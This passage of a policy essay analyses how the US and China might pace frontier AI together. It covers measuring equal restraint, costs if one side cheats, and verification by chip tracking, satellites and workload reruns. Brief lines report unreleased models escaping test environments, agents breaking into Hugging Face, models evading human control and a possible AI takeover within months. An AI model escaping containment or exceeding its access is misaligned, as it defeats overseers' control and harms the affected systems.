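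China also wants looser chip rules. Agreeing with the United States on a line between security and competition would give it a new argument against export controls, and so would Xi's principle about overstretching national security. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing agreed to continue the dialogue even though the September talks left out chip controls.

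The best argument that Washington has neglected an opportunity is that Beijing's attitude to AI safety seems to be changing. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noted in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety until the end of their speeches, but that Xi gave it a prominent place in July. She suggests that the leaders took the dangers of the underlying models more seriously once Chinese models neared the frontier. She is unsure whether the change is opportunistic or whether action will follow.

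Both accounts could be true, since a government can seek customers and influence while also worrying about losing control of AI, much as the United States does when it promotes its exports. Asking Beijing what it meant by "joint testing and possible regulation" would help to distinguish between these motives. The Center for American Progress wanted a working group to explore the phrase, and neither government has publicly explained it since. The offer would look serious if Chinese officials replied with a list of capabilities, a testing method and a consequence for failing, but it was probably rhetoric if they went back to talking about chips and sovereignty.

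### What each side could accept

The two governments' lists of proposals overlap more than their speeches suggest. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and communication about incidents. American think tanks have suggested very similar steps.

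| Whose idea | What the other side could accept | Main risk | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's | A joint list of genuine security threats | Beijing argues that anything missing from the list is only competition | State that the list is incomplete and does not affect chip rules |
| China's | Published rules for reviewing American models | Developers learn how to pass the reviews | Publish the rules but keep the test questions secret |
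| China's | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Testers reveal model secrets or hazardous knowledge | Each country tests its own models and shares only selected methods |
| United States' | Information from AI companies about AI-directed cyberattacks | Companies expose their own weaknesses | Share signs of an attack but not the details of defences |
| United States' | Keeping powerful models away from non-state actors | Chinese companies lose the benefits of open release | Begin with models that cross an agreed danger threshold |

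Brookings has suggested a first list of threats, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would add models that deliberately evade human control. It also recommends limited sharing of test methods, with unofficial experts handling the less sensitive material.

The last step in the table would require the largest sacrifice from China, because open models are central to its strategy abroad. It would also be the most informative, because by keeping a dangerous model's weights private, the Chinese government would give up some of the influence that critics think it wants most.

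Even the easier steps need officials who can carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that in both governments the people who know how to test AI models often lack the authority to act on the results. Before comparing tests, Washington and Beijing would each have to decide who could stop a release if a model failed.

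## What would count as equal restraint

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, but its best models are only months ahead. Both countries could therefore slow down and still disagree about whether they had slowed equally. A common limit on computing power would mostly constrain American companies, while an equal percentage cut would preserve their advantage. An equal delay of a month or two is probably the best first step, because each side would sacrifice something soon without giving up its long-term position.

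### How far behind China is

Data centres are the easiest part of the gap to measure, because satellites can photograph them. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. It uses the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips they contain. The estimated capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%.

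The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip this year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power in total. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The research group Epoch AI, which published both studies, calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory.

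Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, so the gap in the computing power they can use is much smaller. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, and puts the ratio at about 6:1 or 7:1 under present or looser controls. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and how many chips China can make. Even China's present total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

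The gap between the best models is different again. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, which combines test results into a single index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag may grow to as much as nine months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a performance gap of 2.7%, but that percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

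Even a lag in months depends on how it is calculated, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 today. An American model released 14 months ago scored 147, and the next one, released six months ago, scored 152. The lag is 14 months if we count from the weaker American model, six if we count from the stronger one, and about nine if we draw a line between them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' scores, which avoids the extremes.

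All these comparisons are also limited to models that outsiders can test. Goldstein and Salib mention powerful unreleased models that broke out of their test environments inside American companies this year. If American companies hold back more of their best models than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the gap between public models.

### Equal caps and equal cuts

Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power for training and Chinese companies have 15, which is close to Rhodium's ratio.

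| Rule | US | China | Ratio | US gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cap of 50 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 to 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Common cap of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 90 | 5 |
| 30% cut by both | 70 | 10.5 | 6.7 to 1 | 30 | 4.5 |
| US cuts 40%, China cuts 10% | 60 | 13.5 | 4.4 to 1 | 40 | 1.5 |

A Chinese official would probably call the cap of 50 fair because the same limit applies to everyone, while an American official would object that only American companies had to slow down. The American official would probably prefer the 30% cut, since both countries give up the same proportion and the United States gives up more in absolute terms. The Chinese official would object that the cut leaves China as far behind proportionally as before.

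If Chinese computing power doubled every year, the cap of 50 would begin to constrain China after about 21 months. Until then, China's compliance would reveal nothing about its intentions. A one-year cap would expire before it constrained China.

The last rule in the table is a compromise in which both sides cut and the gap narrows. It resembles the principle China put forward in nuclear diplomacy, that the strongest powers cut first and the others follow in reasonable proportion. The percentages are hard to choose, because nothing in the principle favours 40 and 10 over 35 and 20.

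A limit on individual training runs might constrain a leading Chinese company even if China as a whole had far less computing power than the United States, because China could concentrate its chips on one very large run. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China but leads in models by only three to six months, and notes that both countries currently divide their chips among many uses.

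The two governments would also have to agree on a unit of computing power. Cottier and Bye count Huawei's older 910C chip as 0.76 of an H100, while Somala and Bye count its newer 950 as half of one. The newer chip looks worse, probably because the two figures measure different kinds of arithmetic. Huawei is designing its chips to do more of the fast, low-precision calculations that new AI models increasingly use. A cap based only on high-precision calculations would undercount what Chinese chips could do, so Washington would have good reason to reject it.

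Limiting spending instead would avoid that dispute but start another. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for computing power than they would without American controls, so a dollar buys less of it in China.

### Delays, speed limits and danger thresholds

Under an equal delay, companies in both countries would wait the same length of time before taking some step. Amodei, for example, wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. If everyone waits 60 days, a seven-month lead stays at about seven months. The gap might narrow slightly, though, because the delay would most slow the companies that gain most from using AI in their research, which today are probably American.

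A limit on the rate of progress is closest to what Amodei means by pacing. Epoch AI has found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The two countries could agree to halve that rate to seven points a year.

Such a limit can look equal or unequal depending on whether the gap is measured in points or months. Suppose China is eight points behind, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. If both countries slowed to seven points a year, the gap would still be eight points, but it would grow to almost 14 months. Alternatively, the limit could apply only to models that set a new record. China could then keep gaining 14 points a year while the leader gained seven, and it would catch up in almost 14 months.

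The index isn't precise enough for short agreements, though. The 90% range for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, covers more than three points, and a country keeping to the limit would gain only 3.5 points in six months. A company could also score well below the limit by leaving its best model unreleased.

A shared capability threshold would bar both countries from developing AI beyond some dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, until they had adequate safeguards. The United States would normally reach the threshold first. If China were seven months behind, it would give up nothing for the first seven months, so an American opening step that expired after six months would end before China had anything to hold back in return.

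| Rule | Effect on the American lead | Likely American view | Likely Chinese view | When China starts to give something up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cap of 50 | Shrinks and may disappear | Unfair | Fair | After about 21 months |
| 30% cut by both | Same ratio | Fair | Unfair | At once |
| 60-day delay | About the same in months | Mostly fair | Acceptable if temporary | With its next major model |
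| Speed limit for everyone | Same in points, longer in months | Fair | Unfair | At once |
| Speed limit for record-setting models | Shrinks | Unfair | Fair | After it catches up |
| Danger threshold | Disappears at the threshold | Fair only if the danger is clear | Fair | After about seven months |

Beijing would mostly prefer the rules under which its early compliance would reveal the least about its intentions. The main exception is the short delay, which would require China to give up something with its next major model but would not write an American advantage into an agreement.

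### Exchanging different promises

The two sides could also make different promises of roughly equal value. For example, American companies might limit training while Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their most dangerous models or stopped training on the outputs of American models.

A promise by China to restrict the weights of its most powerful models may soon be weak evidence of restraint. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that these models will not remain freely downloadable. If Beijing is going to restrict them for its own reasons, promising to do so would be like the Soviet Union's 1963 offer to stop making bombers it was probably about to phase out. The promise would still help keep dangerous models away from criminals.

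Chinese companies would probably give up more by promising to stop distillation, but Beijing has called American accusations of it groundless, and the companies can't easily promise to stop something they deny doing. A mutual ban on unauthorised distillation would let them accept the rule without admitting they had done it.

Officials could compare such promises by converting them into months of delay. If a 60-day wait set American companies back two months and giving up distillation set Chinese companies back by the same amount, the lead would not change. But nobody has a reliable figure for distillation. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month lag to export controls, China's immature chip industry and the crackdown on distillation together, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

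Each side in a bargain gives up what it values least in return for something it values more, so even a good bargain may not be a good test of intentions. For example, a Chinese promise on model weights in return for an American limit on training might make both countries safer but reveal little about Beijing's intentions.

### Ratios for ships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known agreement to limit rivals unequally. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval negotiators had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for less.

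Japan had good reasons to accept. It could not afford to keep up with American shipbuilding, and the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating. A second treaty in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. It then demanded a "common upper limit" for all the leading navies and walked out of the next conference when the others refused.

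Japan demanded the naval equivalent of the cap of 50, and Washington rejected it for the same reason American officials would probably reject such a cap on AI today. Japan's acceptance of naval limits in 1922 was also a poor guide to what its government would want 12 years later.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) caused resentment in the United States, even though it had better technology than the Soviet Union. An interim agreement in 1972 allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based long-range missile launchers and the United States 1,054. The Americans had more bombers, which the agreement did not count, and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Senator Henry Jackson nevertheless persuaded Congress to insist that future treaties not leave the United States with lower numbers. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal totals, but the Senate never ratified it.

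Both cases suggest that domestic critics judge an agreement by the numbers written in it, even when something outside the agreement makes up the difference. Beijing would find it much harder to defend an agreement that allowed America 70 units and China 10.5 than a 60-day wait that left China just as far behind.

### Permanent second place

Goldstein and Salib's claim that China will not accept permanent second place is plausible, but the word "permanent" matters. Japan accepted second place for over a decade because it expected to do worse in a race.

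China's leaders might make a similar calculation. If they expected the gap in computing power to grow to 17 to 1 by 2030, as in Rhodium's worst scenario for them, a deal that held it at 6.7 to 1 would be an improvement. If they expected it to shrink to 3 to 1, the same deal would be a large concession. A sincere government could therefore accept or refuse the deal depending on its chip forecasts.

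Chinese leaders may also think they are not very far behind. A 2.7% gap in model performance looks easy to close, and a government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a ratio based on data centres.

American statements give Chinese officials reason to fear that a temporary slowdown might be meant to keep China behind for good. Anthropic has described a "window of opportunity to lock in that lead", and in its preferred scenario for 2028, democracies have a commanding advantage.

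An expiry date would help, as would a ratio that narrowed on a fixed schedule, but they may not be enough if AI begins to build its own successors without human help. Rhodium notes that people disagree about whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the advantage would be decisive, being second for six months at the wrong time could become permanent, so Beijing would find even a short deal hard to accept.

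### How a bad yardstick spoils the test

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is sincere, and Washington proposes a permanent 30% cut. If a sincere government would refuse 96% of the time and an insincere one 98% of the time, a refusal lowers the official's estimate only to 49.5%. The refusal mainly shows that China dislikes the terms, which the official already knew.

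A one-year common cap of 50 fails in the opposite way, because China would not reach it within the year. Almost any Chinese government could accept it, so acceptance would leave the estimate at about 50%. If the official mistook this for proof of sincerity, Washington might take a much larger risk in the next agreement.

The same applies to American refusals. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi reported. An American government that wanted mutual restraint might still refuse a cap that slowed only its own companies. Beijing would be wrong to treat such a refusal as proof that Washington wanted domination.

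Before making an offer, American officials could ask whether they would accept it if China had the 100 units and the United States had the 15. They could also offer Beijing a choice between, for example, a short delay of equal length for both countries and a cut that narrowed the gap. If China refused both, it might still be acting out of distrust, but its refusal would be much harder to attribute to how the offers measured equal restraint.

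## What a step costs if China does not match it

If China openly ignored a six-week American slowdown, the United States would lose at most a modest part of its lead, provided that American companies could restart quickly. It could lose far more if China only pretended to slow down, because the United States might hold back for months before discovering the deception.

### An upper limit on the loss

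Let *f* be the share of normal progress that a step halts, *T* the length of the step, and *D* the time the United States needs to find out that China isn't matching and return to full speed. The lead lost is then at most

*f* × (*T* + *D*).

Suppose the US lead is 26 weeks, the step lasts six weeks and Washington needs two weeks to react. A complete halt in US progress would shorten the lead by up to eight weeks, or 31%. A step that halted only a tenth of progress would shorten it by less than one week. The table below shows the loss from the same six-week step if Washington takes longer to react.

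| Time to detect and resume | All progress halted | Half halted | A tenth halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8 weeks (31% of the lead) | 4 weeks (15%) | 0.8 weeks (3%) |
| 13 weeks | 19 weeks (73%) | 9.5 weeks (37%) | 1.9 weeks (7%) |
| 52 weeks | 58 weeks (more than all of it) | 29 weeks (more than all of it) | 5.8 weeks (22%) |

These figures are for a restraint that Washington keeps in place until it learns whether China has matched it. If the step instead lapses after six weeks, American companies can resume even if Washington still doesn't know, and *D* shrinks to the time they need to restart.

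The limit does not hold if China speeds up during the step, for example because it has bought more chips, or if American companies cannot regain their old pace. The loss may also be smaller than the limit, because Chinese developers learn from American models and so may slow down when American companies do. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. China would then be moving at between a third and two-thirds of its usual pace, and an eight-week halt would shorten the American lead by roughly three to five weeks. A short step would probably slow China less, since Chinese companies could still copy existing American models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial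 Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, expect a lone American pause to gain only about six months.

### What Anthropic's delay is likely to cost

Anthropic's six-week delay covers pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By that estimate, it slows progress by 5% to 7% while it lasts. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the delayed training run can use the results.

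The model simulates how AI takes over AI research and how much this speeds up the development of the next models. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. To forecast that milestone, the AI Futures Project relies heavily on the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which it considers flawed but the best single piece of evidence. One forecaster had thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year after seeing a single new Anthropic model. Lifland thinks the estimated delay of two to three days is slightly too low, and it is the middle of a wide range. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the delay is small than of its exact size.

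A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence with the same model.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
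|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

During each wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. The delays would be even longer if they had to stop work.

These estimates assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout. If the United States alone kept a 60-day wait until superintelligence, the 126 days would use up 69% of a 26-week lead, so a 60-day rule is a modest opening step only if it expires.

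In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei instead calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay in calendar time, but Lifland's measure, how much later dangerous AI arrives, is the better guide to how much of its lead the United States would lose.

### Why a safe step reveals little

If a Chinese company copied Anthropic's delay and kept its other research going, it would also lose only a few days of progress. Under the signalling model, that is far too small a loss to deter faking.

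Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that even the 14-day wait is hopelessly small. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. His objection is about safety, but a short wait is also a weak test of Chinese intentions, because China could match it without giving up much.

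A series of growing steps eases this problem. Suppose the United States halts half of its progress for two weeks, then four, then eight, and takes each longer step only if China has matched the last. The United States needs two weeks to react when China stops matching.

| What China does | American lead lost | Progress China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Matches nothing | 2 weeks | None |
| Matches the two-week step only | 3 weeks | 1 week |
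| Matches the two- and four-week steps | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Matches all three | None | 7 weeks |
| Fakes all three, and is caught at the end | 8 weeks | None |

China's sacrifices add up over successive steps, but the United States can lose ground only on the one step China has not matched, because a step both sides really take leaves the American lead unchanged. This advantage disappears if China can fake its matching steps. Washington would also learn little until the larger, later steps.

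annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period that could grow from 10 days to 90. The reason for the growth is that more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, but a government could make each increase depend on a Chinese match.

If the step expired automatically, Washington could resume development without accusing Beijing of anything. But a complete halt of six weeks might end before the Chinese leadership had discussed it. Slowing progress by 10% for six months would give Beijing four times as long to reply and would shorten the US lead by at most 2.8 weeks, much less than the halt would. However, outsiders would struggle to notice a 10% slowdown in either country.

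If China does appear to match, fixed review dates would be better than automatic expiry, which could end a deal that was working. Washington could renew the restraint every six weeks, but only if inspectors had seen the evidence both governments specified in advance, such as records from named data centres. The restraint should end by default, so that an official who wants to extend it has to show that China is complying. The AI Futures Project suggests a more flexible version, in which the United States would respond in kind to Chinese regulation and relax its own limits if China accelerated.

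Companies also need to be able to restart quickly. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is to make them spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would stop frontier training but keep the chips running and earning money. Companies could still stockpile training data for later and make their existing models cheaper to run. That would reduce the American loss, but also how much China would sacrifice by matching. In a long international deal, the unused training capacity could become dangerous, because AI might advance very quickly if the deal collapsed.

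Another approach is to choose steps that require a company to give up something substantial but give a rival nothing. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to work such as alignment. No Chinese company gains a model or a chip from this, but if the move slows Anthropic, the lead over Chinese companies still shrinks. Beijing also cannot easily see what the staff are doing. And a company that is racing might want better-aligned models anyway, so the sacrifice alone does not show that it is willing to hold back.

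The United States may lose the least from a pause if it uses the time to improve security. If China could steal an American model soon after it was finished, the American lead would be worth little. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead once AI became superhuman.

### How to check a match

Washington would notice an open refusal within days, but hidden cheating could take much longer to find, depending on what China had promised and what inspectors could see.

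| Method | What exists now | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Partial records of who owns chips | Smuggled chips and old stocks |
| Satellite monitoring | Reliable for large data centres | Small sites, and the work inside large ones |
| Visits by inspectors | Ready to use if both countries agree | What happens between visits |
| Checks on training work | Small pilots | Work at undeclared sites |
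| Embedded evaluators | In place at Anthropic | Whatever the company hides from them |
| Intelligence | In use | Small, disciplined teams |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make the necessary parts. In principle, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. In China, tracking would also require access to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

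Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about three days. A run 100 times larger would take more than nine months on the same chips. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a limit on very large runs than for enforcing one as strict as MIRI's. Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

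A country could try to hide a large data center by concealing its power supply or building it underwater. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that military reactors might supply this covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that underwater sites are possible but a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives, partly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. The best time to detect an underwater site would be during construction, by monitoring the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

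Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspection visits possible now, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests leaving tamper-evident cameras behind, as nuclear inspectors do.

A more precise method is to record the data passing between chips and rerun a random sample of the declared work. If the results differ from the record, the operator may have lied about what the chips were doing. Suppose inspectors rerun 1% of all work segments, and a cheater disguises forbidden training as 100 ordinary segments. The inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them, and a 95% chance if there are 300.

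This technology is at an early stage. Amodo, an engineering firm, describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. IFP says that barely 50 people work in the field, even on an optimistic count, and that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes.

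A waiting period requires different checks. In annawang's proposal, a company would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights), then wait the required number of days before using the model for anything but safety testing. The hash would prove that the model existed on that date, but not that the company had left it unused beforehand. To check that, evaluators inside the company would have to examine how staff and AI agents were using the model.

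Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But the AI Futures Project expects it to be harder for the United States and China to agree on auditors than for Washington to choose its own.

Until these tools are ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking. They can intercept messages, recruit sources and follow chip sales. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests interviewing researchers and running sting operations. But the paper warns that AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves few other physical traces.

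Nobody has good figures for how long cheating would go undetected. Analysts would probably notice a very large new data centre before it began operating. A forbidden training run in an existing data centre might be discovered only when the developer released the model months later, or not at all. A small research team could stay hidden for years, as much of the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of the reaction time for an open refusal, but far too optimistic for hidden cheating.

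### Losses to American rivals

A company that slows down alone may lose more ground to its American competitors than the United States loses to China. If Anthropic were eight weeks ahead of OpenAI, an eight-week halt would erase its lead, but the American lead over China would hardly change because OpenAI would keep working.

Companies sometimes accept this loss. Axios reports that OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A national rule would spread the burden across American companies and send Beijing a clearer message, but it would risk the whole American lead instead of one company's.

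### When AI speeds up AI research

In August, IFP reported that the length of the software tasks AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. Over eight weeks, the tasks AI can handle become 20% longer at the August rate and about 43% longer at the November rate.

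Faster progress makes each week of lead more valuable. If both countries' models improve at the November rate, a 26-week lead lets American models handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as Chinese models can. If that lead shrank by eight weeks, they could handle tasks only 2.2 times as long.

Some people fear that even a short delay could become irreversible once AI does most AI research, because the country with the best model would use it to build the next one sooner. There are early signs of this effect. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who said that using a new model before its release had let his team bring some plans forward by six months. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. In August, though, IFP found only limited evidence that automation was already speeding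 up AI progress in general.

The United States would risk much more if China pretended to match a halt for months than if it openly refused and the halt ended within weeks. Suppose the United States would automate AI research in 10 weeks and China in 36. After an eight-week halt, the United States would get there in week 18, still 18 weeks before China. But if it stopped for six weeks and then took another 26 to discover that China was cheating and resume, it would get there in week 42, six weeks after China. By then, China's automated researchers might be improving its models faster than American companies could catch up.

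The risk of losing ground to China is a reason to test its intentions early, while a mistake is easier to repair, and to avoid a complete halt that relies on weak inspections. It is not a good reason to rule out every step, because racing is also risky. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, losing eight weeks to China is less dangerous than continuing to race.
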